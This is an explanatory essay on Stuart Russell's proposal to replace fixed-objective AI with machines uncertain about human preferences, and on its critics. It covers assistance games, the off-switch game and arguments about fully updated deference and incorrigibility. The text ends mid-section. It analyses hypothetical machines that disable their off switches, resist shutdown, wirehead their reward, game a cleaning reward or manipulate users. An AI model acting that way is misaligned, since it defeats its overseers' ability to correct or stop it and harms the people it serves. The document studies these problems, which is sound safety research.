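# Reforming the standard model of AI versus abandoning autonomy as the goal

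## What is the standard model of AI, and what does autonomy mean in this dispute?

The standard model of artificial intelligence is the practice of building machines that optimize a fixed objective, supplied by people and fully known to the machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave it that name, and it describes most AI research since the 1950s. Between 2018 and 2022, two groups of critics argued that this was the wrong goal for the field, but they disagreed about what should replace it. Russell would keep machines that act by themselves but make them uncertain about what people want, so that they ask, defer and let people switch them off. Other critics, including the statistician Michael Jordan, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, reject autonomous machines as the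 goal. They would rather build tools under human control and infrastructure that supports a whole society.

A good deal of the disagreement turns on the word "autonomy", which the critics use for at least three different things.

### Agents and objectives

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The word doesn't imply acting on someone's behalf, as it does for an estate agent. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) gives people, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats as examples. Designing an AI system means designing the process inside the agent that turns a stream of perceptions into a stream of actions.

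The objective is what those actions should achieve. Designers can write it as a goal (a condition that either holds or doesn't), a cost to minimize, or a reward or utility to maximize. In the standard model, people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

A route planner is about the simplest case. The designer gives it a map, a destination and a cost for each stretch of road, and it searches for the route with the lowest total cost. Suppose the cost is minutes of driving. The way through town has stretches of 10 and 15 minutes, and the ring road has stretches of 12 and 9. The planner compares 25 with 21 and returns the ring road. On a real map, the hard part is finding the best route without trying them all, but the principle is the same. Passing a school at closing time makes no difference to the answer unless somebody has included it in the cost.

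Reinforcement learning covers cases where the results of an action are uncertain and the machine has to find them out by trying. At each step the learner observes the state it is in, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The designer supplies the rule that produces the rewards and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes the expected value of

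r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With γ at 0.9, a certain reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 today, so the learner would wait for it if the alternative were 7 at once, but not if the alternative were 8. It improves by updating its estimates of how much reward each state leads to, or by adjusting the policy directly. Older methods from economics and operations research typically handle problems of up to about a million states; reinforcement learning, Russell notes, has coped with Go, which has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

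The planner starts with a model of how its world works, while the learner is uncertain about this. Neither is uncertain about the objective, and the learner treats the reward as the final standard for what is worth doing.

### How acting rationally won

Researchers have not always agreed on this definition of AI. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (fourth edition, 2021), Russell and Peter Norvig sort the field's definitions by whether they concern thought or behavior, and by whether they measure success against people or against an ideal standard of rationality.

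| | Measured against people | Measured against an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Thinking humanly: a program reasons the way people do | Thinking rationally: a program draws correct conclusions |
| Behavior | Acting humanly: a program passes for a person | Acting rationally: a program does what best achieves its objective |

The best-known version of acting humanly is Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a computer passes if someone asking it written questions can't tell whether a person or a machine is answering. Researchers spent little effort on passing it. Russell and Norvig compare AI with flight, where inventors succeeded once they stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels.

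The goal of building machines that think humanly drew more serious work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote the General Problem Solver around 1961, wanted it to get the right answer and also to match the order and timing of human subjects' steps. This research needs experiments on people, and it grew into cognitive science.

The logical approach goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. By 1965, programs could in principle solve any solvable problem stated in logical notation. But ordinary logic requires knowledge that is certain, and nobody knows the rules of politics or war the way they know the rules of chess. Probability theory made it possible to reason with uncertain knowledge, but reaching good conclusions does not by itself make a machine act on them.

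A rational agent acts to get the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. Russell and Norvig give two reasons why this definition prevailed. First, it is more general than correct inference, which is only one way of acting well. Someone who snatches a hand off a hot stove has done the right thing without deducing anything. Second, it can be stated exactly in mathematics, so researchers can derive designs that provably meet it, which they mostly cannot do if the target is human behavior. In practice the standard has to be loosened somewhat, because always finding the best action takes too much computation in any complicated setting.

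Russell traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means." In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people should maximize the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced monetary value with utility, an internal measure of what an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based the theory on axioms. One axiom, transitivity, requires someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water to rank tea above water. They showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function.

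This result probably did a lot to make a single number look like an adequate way to write down a purpose. But it concerns an agent that already has preferences, and doesn't address where a machine's preferences should come from. Aristotle's remark also takes the ends as given. In the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) described the right action as the one that makes the agent most successful, and acknowledged that this left the problem of deciding how and when to evaluate success.

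Neighboring fields work in the same way:

- In control theory, a controller minimizes a cost function.
- In operations research, a policy maximizes a sum of rewards.
- In statistics, a decision rule minimizes a loss function, which measures how bad its errors are.
- In economics, a decision maker maximizes utility, or some measure of social welfare.

A challenge to the standard model therefore reaches well beyond AI, and it comes partly from the people who taught the model. In the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig call it a useful guide that is "probably not the right model in the long run", because it assumes that people can give the machine a complete objective. That works for chess, where the game supplies the objective, but not for driving. A car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount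 of progress toward the destination, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger on board. Russell and Norvig think such questions are difficult to settle in advance, and they expect wrong answers to do more harm as machines become more intelligent.

### Automation and autonomy

People often use "automatic" and "autonomous" interchangeably, and the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, at first did too. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) defined autonomy as whatever allows an action of a system to be automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written by a different group, distinguished the two. It defined an automated system as one that follows prescriptive rules with no deviation, and an autonomous system as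 one that can "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals", using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation.

A thermostat is an agent in Russell's sense, but only an automated one. A drone is automated when it follows a fixed rule, such as turning for home whenever it loses radio contact, and autonomous when it chooses what to do, such as working out a new path around an obstacle. It can do both on one flight. The 2012 task force wanted the Pentagon to give up its scales of "levels of autonomy" partly because a system can be at several levels at once. The scales also draw attention to the computer, when designers need to work out how to divide the work between the computer and its operator.

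In 2016, the Defense Science Board defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity with the authority to act within set boundaries. This is more modest than the word suggests, and the study group accepted that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. The definition is also very wide. It covers both "autonomy at rest", meaning software that plans or advises, and "autonomy in motion", meaning robots and vehicles. The group's commercial examples included IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments to doctors. By that standard, a route planner arguably has a little autonomy even when a person is steering, and hardly anyone in this dispute objects to route planners. The definition is useful for distinguishing autonomy from automation, but it doesn't identify what the critics oppose.

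### What the critics mean by autonomy

Sometimes the complaint is about machines that act without a person controlling each step. This is the plainest meaning of autonomy and the closest to engineering. When a car steers itself or an aircraft lands itself, the question is whether anyone can notice a mistake and correct it in time. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees and can differ between functions. The 2012 task force maintained that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level. Even if that is true, it isn't very reassuring, since "some level" could mean a person watching closely or a person who set the mission yesterday. Shneiderman's work is mostly about this problem.

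Russell worries about machines that pursue goals of their own. In the standard model, people supply all the goals, but a goal becomes the machine's own in the sense that the machine then pursues it as written, even in circumstances where the people who wrote it would object. This does not require the machine to become conscious and invent new purposes. For Russell, high competence and an incomplete instruction are enough. His worry does not apply to a machine that works unsupervised for hours, so long as it continues to serve what people actually want.

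Lanier, Weyl and Jordan also criticize a third idea, that AI is an intelligence that exists independently of people. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), whose seven authors include Jordan and Weyl, opens with Edgar Allan Poe's account of a chess-playing automaton. Spectators took it for "a pure machine, unconnected with human agency in its movements", but a human player was hidden inside. *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (Weyl and Lanier, 2020) makes a similar point about a program that tells cats from dogs. The program can be described as a machine that has learned to see, or as the work of many people whose examples together defined the visible difference between the two animals for the first time.

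These authors think the way AI is described affects what engineers build. Siddarth and colleagues reason that if independence from people is the measure of success, a system looks more impressive the more resources go into it and the fewer people take part, and control over capital ends up with a small group. Weyl was still making the case in December 2025, arguing in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* that digital systems separated from people become dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them in balance, and are not useful because they have no place in how people produce things.

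People often make the three complaints together. OpenAI's mission statement, which Siddarth and colleagues quote, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A reader could object to the lack of step-by-step control, to the objectives such systems would pursue, or to the idea that their intelligence does not depend on anyone else.

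A system can also have one kind of autonomy without another. A welding robot may run unattended all night, and no one credits it with a mind. A program that labels photographs only on request doesn't act on its own, yet Weyl and Lanier would still dispute the claim that it taught itself. Russell's ideal machine would act on its own but have no aims except those of the people it serves. That answers his own complaint, but would not by itself satisfy someone who thinks the lone intelligent machine is the wrong thing to build.

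### The main texts

The technical work came first, in papers of 2016 and 2017. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell introduced the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows at the start. They argued that a machine certain of its objective has no reason to let anyone switch it off. In an essay published in 2018 and again in 2019, Jordan argued that trying to imitate human intelligence distracts researchers from the systems of data and computation that societies need. Russell wrote *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, for a general audience. He argued that machines with fixed objectives grow more dangerous as they grow more capable, because people cannot state completely what they want. Shneiderman presented his framework in February 2020 and criticized designers for assuming that more automation must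 mean less human control. In an essay WIRED published on March 15, 2020, Weyl and Lanier described AI as an ideology in which a small technical elite builds machines to replace people while hiding how much those machines depend on people. Siddarth and colleagues argued in a paper dated December 1, 2021, that the pursuit of autonomous intelligence that surpasses humans wrongly treats intelligence as solitary rather than social, and concentrates power. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman extended his criticism to the habit of designing machines as teammates or substitutes for people.

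## How would Russell change the standard model?

Russell argues that the standard model becomes more of a problem as machines become more capable. People cannot write down everything they care about. A capable optimizer exploits whatever they left out, and it then has a reason to stop them from correcting it. Russell concludes that writing objectives more carefully won't fix this, and that machines should treat the objective as something they still have to learn.

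### Why a fixed objective goes wrong

On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell gave the example of a passenger who asks a self-driving car to go to the airport. On the way, a hospital calls to say that the passenger's child has been run over, or the car gets stuck in traffic and the last flight leaves. In either case the passenger may no longer want to go to the airport, and a human driver would see that at once. A car built on the standard model would keep driving there because reaching the airport is its only purpose.

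He makes the same point with the example of fetching coffee. Someone who asks a friend to fetch coffee means that they would, on the whole, rather have coffee than not. The friend knows not to kill anyone or empty a bank account to get it. If they are at a desert gas station 250 miles from the nearest town and it has no coffee, the friend asks whether tea would do. A machine with coffee as its fixed objective would cross the desert to get it and return ten days later.

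Russell thinks a list of exceptions added to the objective would never be complete, partly because people don't know their own preferences. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he can't tell a machine whether he likes it. Designers face the same problem with everyday goals. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that most people would say they want "collision avoidance" from an autonomous car. She said she had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that was avoiding a collision with something like a plastic bag.

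An incomplete objective matters because whatever it omits has a weight of zero, so an optimizer will give up any amount of it for a small gain in something the objective includes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever.

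Russell's most frequent example is social media. Recommendation algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they see. An algorithm can do that by learning what people like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Users with extreme political views are apparently more predictable. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that algorithms have already changed people in this way, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That is a very large empirical claim. We can infer from the objective that an algorithm could gain by changing its users, but not how much any algorithm has changed them.

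These problems get worse as machines improve. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell accepted that the standard model works while machines are stupid, because people can reset a machine that has the wrong objective and try again. Giving the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than people would be like starting a chess match against it, and people would lose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had a similar worry in 1960, after he saw Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play far better than Samuel did. Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be certain they have given it the purpose they actually want.

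Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell thinks this underestimates the machine, and he draws on an argument that the researcher Steve Omohundro made in 2008. A machine that is off can't achieve its objective, so almost any objective gives it a reason to stay on. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In his 2020 talk *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that by the same reasoning the robot should disable its off switch and also Taser the other customers at Starbucks.

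In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell considers the suggestion that designers could leave self-preservation out of a machine's objective, and answers that it would arise anyway. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is off. The argument applies only to machines that can work out that they have an off switch and do something about it. A route planner can't, which is probably why the problem seemed remote for so long.

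### A definition borrowed from people

Russell traces the problem to how AI researchers define intelligence. People are considered intelligent insofar as they act in ways that are likely to achieve their objectives, and researchers applied the same definition to machines. This is reasonable for people, because their objectives are their own. But a machine has only the objectives somebody gives it, so its success is measured against what that person wrote down rather than what they wanted. For this reason, Russell calls the standard model "a mistake", despite everything it has achieved.

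Russell would replace the standard model with a definition of beneficial machines, under which a machine is beneficial insofar as people can expect its actions to achieve human objectives. The machine must serve these objectives even though they stay in people's heads and it has to work out what they are. Russell calls the old view of intelligence "unary", because it concerns a machine and its objective, and the new one "binary", because a machine can be beneficial only in relation to somebody. The standard model still applies as a special case, for games such as Go where people can state the whole objective.

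*Human Compatible* turns the new definition into three principles:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

Preferences, in the technical sense used here, rank complete futures and gambles between futures, so they cover anything a person might care about. A machine can serve a preference without sharing it. A household robot should learn from its owner's behavior that the owner wants coffee in the morning, but the robot doesn't need to want coffee itself. In an earlier version of the first principle, Russell added that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself.

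Russell defines "what people do" just as broadly, to include choices, inaction, commands, permissions, the objects people make and the institutions they set up. Even silence can be informative, since a person who doesn't answer a question may be annoyed by it. Books and films hold an enormous record of people doing things and of other people reacting.

In the standard model, "fetch the coffee" defines the robot's objective, whereas under Russell's reform it is evidence about a much larger set of preferences. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of 2019 slides, Russell says the robot should infer that coffee is worth more to this person than it would otherwise have estimated, other things being equal. The robot may still know almost nothing about the person's other preferences, but it can act anyway if it leaves the rest of the world as it found it. Leaving things alone is usually safe because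 the world is already roughly the result of people acting on their preferences, so a vase on a table, for example, is probably where somebody wants it.

Russell's late colleague Robert Wilensky encountered the same problem with the Unix Consultant, a program that helped people manage their files. If a user asks for more disk space, deleting every file would satisfy the request. But the user needs most of those files for the larger plan behind the request, so a better response is to offer to empty the trash.

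People also make mistakes, which complicates the third principle. Lee Sedol, a former world Go champion, made losing moves against the program AlphaGo. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell suggested starting from choices that take no calculation. When someone picks a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be absurd to suppose they prefer the coal and keep choosing badly. From there the machine can work toward harder cases, but it needs a realistic model of how people fall short of their own aims. Russell lists building such a model among the open research problems, along with how to weigh different people's preferences and what to do when a person's preferences change.

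### Why the machine must be able to learn more

Making a machine uncertain about its objective does not, by itself, change anything. Suppose an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the machine has no way to find out which, the best it can do is take the average:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

It then behaves exactly like a machine whose designer told it that the action is worth 4. It does serious harm one time in five, and its calculation gives it no reason to check first.

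The same holds for long sequences of decisions. Write θ for the person's unknown preferences, R(s, a; θ) for the reward from taking action a in state s if those are the preferences, and b(θ) for the probability that the machine assigns to each θ. Averaging over θ gives

R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ)

where the sum runs over every possible θ. R̄ is an ordinary, fully known reward function. If no further evidence about θ can arrive, the policy that is best for R̄ is also best for the uncertain machine, and the machine is back in the standard model.

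The equivalence fails when the machine can get evidence about the objective, because it can then make its later actions depend on what it learns. It may be worth asking a question or putting off an irreversible step. Russell suspects that the equivalence is one reason AI researchers neglected uncertainty about objectives for so long. In the 1980s they accepted that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but they kept assuming perfect knowledge of the objective. Russell finds this hard to justify for problems such as recommending medical treatment, where nobody knows at the outset what a given patient, family, doctor and insurer want. For Russell, the main difference is that in the new model, information about preferences flows from people to the machine at "run-time", while the machine is working.

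Russell gives two reasons why a reinforcement learner wouldn't reliably find out what a person wants, even if that person supplied its reward after every step. People can't always put an accurate number on what has just happened. The learner also treats the number as the thing to maximize, so a capable one could do best by forcing the person to send the highest number all the time, a failure known as wireheading.

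Under the reform, the number a person sends is only an action, which the machine treats as possibly mistaken evidence of what that person prefers. Forcing the person to send high numbers would destroy the evidence and leave the machine worse off. Making the person easier to please wouldn't help the machine either, provided that the designers define its payoff by the person's original preferences.

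Beyond household robots, Russell wants researchers to remove the assumption of a known objective from search, planning, reinforcement learning and the rest of the field. He gives the example of software that labels photographs. Designers typically train such software as if all wrong labels were equally bad, though labeling a person as a gorilla is far worse than confusing two breeds of dog. A reformed system would be uncertain about how bad each mistake is. It would label the safe cases, answer "don't know" for others, and ask people for guidance.

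### The assistance game

The assistance game makes this precise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, define a game between a person, H, and a machine, M. It consists of:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set of actions for each player, A_H and A_M
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_M), which gives the probability of each next state s′ once both players have acted
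- a set Θ of possible preferences, of which the person has one, θ
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), which both players receive
- a prior P₀(s, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and preferences
- a discount factor γ

Chance picks the starting state and θ according to the prior. Only the person observes θ, but the person and the machine both know the prior. At each step, both see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The machine receives the same payoff as the person, so it gains nothing from a result the person dislikes.

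The person "knows" θ only in the sense that they act on their preferences reliably enough for the model to work. They can't write θ down. If they could, a programmer could put it into the machine and there would be no need for a game. Russell compares this to the way people hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to state the acoustic rule.

The machine learns by Bayes' rule. If π_H(a_H | s, θ) is the probability that a person with preferences θ would take action a_H in state s, then after seeing a_H the machine's new belief is

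b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

where ∝ means that the machine rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Preferences that made the person's action likely gain probability, and the others lose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine needs no other record of the past. Some best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief.

In their worked example, a person and a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two items. The machine watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Russell uses a person with θ = 0.49, who very slightly prefers staples.

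| The person makes | Value | The machine then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Working alone, this person would make two staples. When the machine is watching, the person does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less now but leads the machine to do something worth 4.10 more. The same reasoning applies to anyone who is close to indifferent. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 for any θ, so one of each is better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, about 0.554.

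A machine that expects this can interpret the choice correctly. If the person chooses two staples, the machine can rule out every θ above 0.446. The remaining values average about 0.22, and for that average 90 staples are clearly best. The person teaches and the machine learns because they share a payoff, without anyone instructing them to do so.

### How it differs from inverse reinforcement learning

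The game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998. This method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behavior and looking for the reward function that would explain it. Russell told Quanta Magazine that he connected the method with his worries about objectives during a conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Machines that didn't know what people prefer could use something like it to learn.

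Used by itself, inverse reinforcement learning has two faults. First, a machine that adopts the reward function it infers from watching a person make coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the machine the permanent objective of maximizing the person's reward. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person acts as an expert would with nobody watching. An expert making coffee efficiently won't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. In an assistance game, the person can stop to explain, and the robot can ask what a button does or try making a cup itself.

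Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to test how much this matters. In the first half of each run, a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other areas. An "instructive" one also passed through the other good area. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the instructive demonstrations did better than the expert ones on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true preferences.

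Algorithms produced both kinds of demonstration, with no people involved. The result therefore supports the claim that teaching helps when a machine learns in this way, but it is no evidence that ordinary users would teach well. In a follow-up, the robot did best when it assumed that its teacher was good but imperfect. It learned nothing if it assumed the teacher acted randomly, and if it assumed the teacher was perfect, too many different preferences would have led to the same path.

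Finding the best joint plan for two players with private information generally takes computation that grows doubly exponentially. The assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to convert it into a problem for a single decision maker who can't see the whole state, but their conversion left a very large number of possible actions to consider. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the person again taught and the machine interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

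Even when the computation is feasible, its result is hard to apply, because it finds the best pair of policies as if a designer could program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that the approach might help train people to be better teachers.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to Turing's plan of turning off the power. A machine is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the machine has only probabilities for its possible values. The machine moves first. It can switch itself off, act at once and so bypass the off switch, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

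| The machine's choice | The person would allow the action | The person would switch the machine off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Take the earlier action, worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, and the person never errs, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

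0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring to the person doubles the expected payoff from 4 to 8, because the person's veto prevents an expected harm of 0.2 × 20 = 4. A machine whose only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences will therefore leave its off switch working.

Quanta Magazine describes a version in which Robbie the robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking her first is worth 18.

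The theorem covers any set of probabilities. Write Δ for the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. If the person is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when U is at least 0, then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

The first quantity is how much waiting adds compared with switching off, and the second is how much it adds compared with acting at once. In the worked case they are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both quantities are positive and waiting is strictly better. This is a case of the familiar result in decision theory that free information never has negative value to a rational decision maker.

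High confidence shrinks the incentive to wait, but only complete certainty removes it. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. Like the coffee robot, a machine that is certain the action is worth 10 can't gain by waiting, and it loses if there is any chance that the person will stop it by mistake.

The person's choice also has to depend on U. If the machine expected the switch to go off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 2 and acting would be better. Earlier work didn't treat the person's choice as information about U. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach could at best produce a machine that had no preference between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

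### When the person makes mistakes

Real people do err. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is more than the 4 from acting at once only if e is below 1/3. As the machine becomes surer that the action is good, it can tolerate fewer mistakes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
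|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

This matters for Russell's reform because a machine in an assistance game is supposed to learn. The more it learns about someone's preferences, the more accurate that person has to be for the machine to keep deferring to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and think the machine is sometimes right not to defer. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Critics of the theorem doubt that people should want a powerful machine to make that judgment about adults.

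A fixed error rate is a little harsh on people, who are more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by making the probability that the person allows the action

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how unreliable the person is. With β at 10, the person wrongly stops the good action about 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only about 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which still beats 4.

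If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions match what is good for them. The second is the expected loss from deferring if those decisions were unrelated to U. The machine does better by deferring when the first term is larger.

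Later work relaxed these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let an imperfectly rational person send the machine a message about their preferences, sometimes with a penalty for sending it. They again find that the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. This result applies to machines that maximize the person's utility. A designer could also make a machine accept shutdown, whatever it knew, by rewarding it for doing so.

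Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied how uncertain a machine should be when it gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct. Extra uncertainty strengthened the machine's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

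### What the theorem assumes

The original theorem is a statement about a single decision, and it rests on several conditions:

- The machine's payoff really is the person's payoff.
- The person can tell whether the action would be good for them, and chooses accordingly.
- The machine's probabilities leave room for the action to be bad.
- Asking costs nothing, and the machine then does what it announced.
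- The machine can learn about U only from the person's decision to use the switch or not.

Most of these are simplifications that a designer might hope to relax. But even a small drawback to asking would matter, because at 0.99 confidence waiting gains only 0.2. A machine that gave any real weight to a person's time would soon stop asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the last condition an important limitation. A machine with another way to learn about U might do best to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide whether to act.

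## Does uncertainty about preferences keep a machine under human control?

Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer to people only while they know something relevant that it doesn't, and only if its designers have described the range of possible preferences roughly correctly. Most objections to Russell's reform concern cases where one of these conditions fails.

### Deference after the machine has learned

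Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* works through a case with three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, which the machine considers equally likely. No single outcome is good under all three. The machine comes to favor U₁ and acts on it, and then it sees its programmers walking toward the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. If it carries on, the best it can manage for now is a compromise, c. If it shuts down, the programmers will pursue whichever function is right, because they know which one that is. So the machine accepts shutdown whenever

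½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would reach by themselves in each case.

Suppose the compromise is worth 40 under either function, and people working alone would reach 60. The machine then shuts down. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it identifies the right function, and then optimize that one. If it is a much better optimizer than people are, this might be worth 90, so it resists shutdown. It has a reason to resist even before it finishes learning if it can predict that it will later do better by acting without interference.

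Designers can't secure human control by keeping the machine uncertain forever. The machine gains from letting people take over only if their behavior depends on the right utility function, and in that case it can learn about that function by watching them. If no observation could ever resolve its uncertainty, the machine would in effect be operating under the standard model again.

A good reply to all this is that if the machine's candidates include the person's real preferences, and it has learned them correctly, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be bad by the person's own standards. People want an off switch to catch mistakes, and in this case there would be none to catch. Arbital largely concedes this. If designers had a starting point from which learning reliably led to true human values, they could let the machine improve itself at any speed. But nobody knows how to write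 one, and as of 2017 every formal proposal had quickly failed.

The disagreement is mostly about the prior, meaning the preferences that the machine considers possible at the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a dispute between Russell's center at Berkeley and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its example is a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The machine is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell proposes, but only about which color humans prefer.

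### When the designers get the model wrong

A very small programming error can be enough to stop a machine from following human advice, even if it is uncertain about human preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Carey then supposes a one-in-ten chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action even if the person's advice changes its beliefs about θ.

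In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss, averaged over all cases, is 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average whatever advice they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the machine treats a shutdown order as just more evidence about θ.

Programmers could instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command. The person can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores them, which makes the game worth 0.9. This works until the machine finds a route on which nobody can give the order, and a faulty machine will take that route. Carey tries two repairs:

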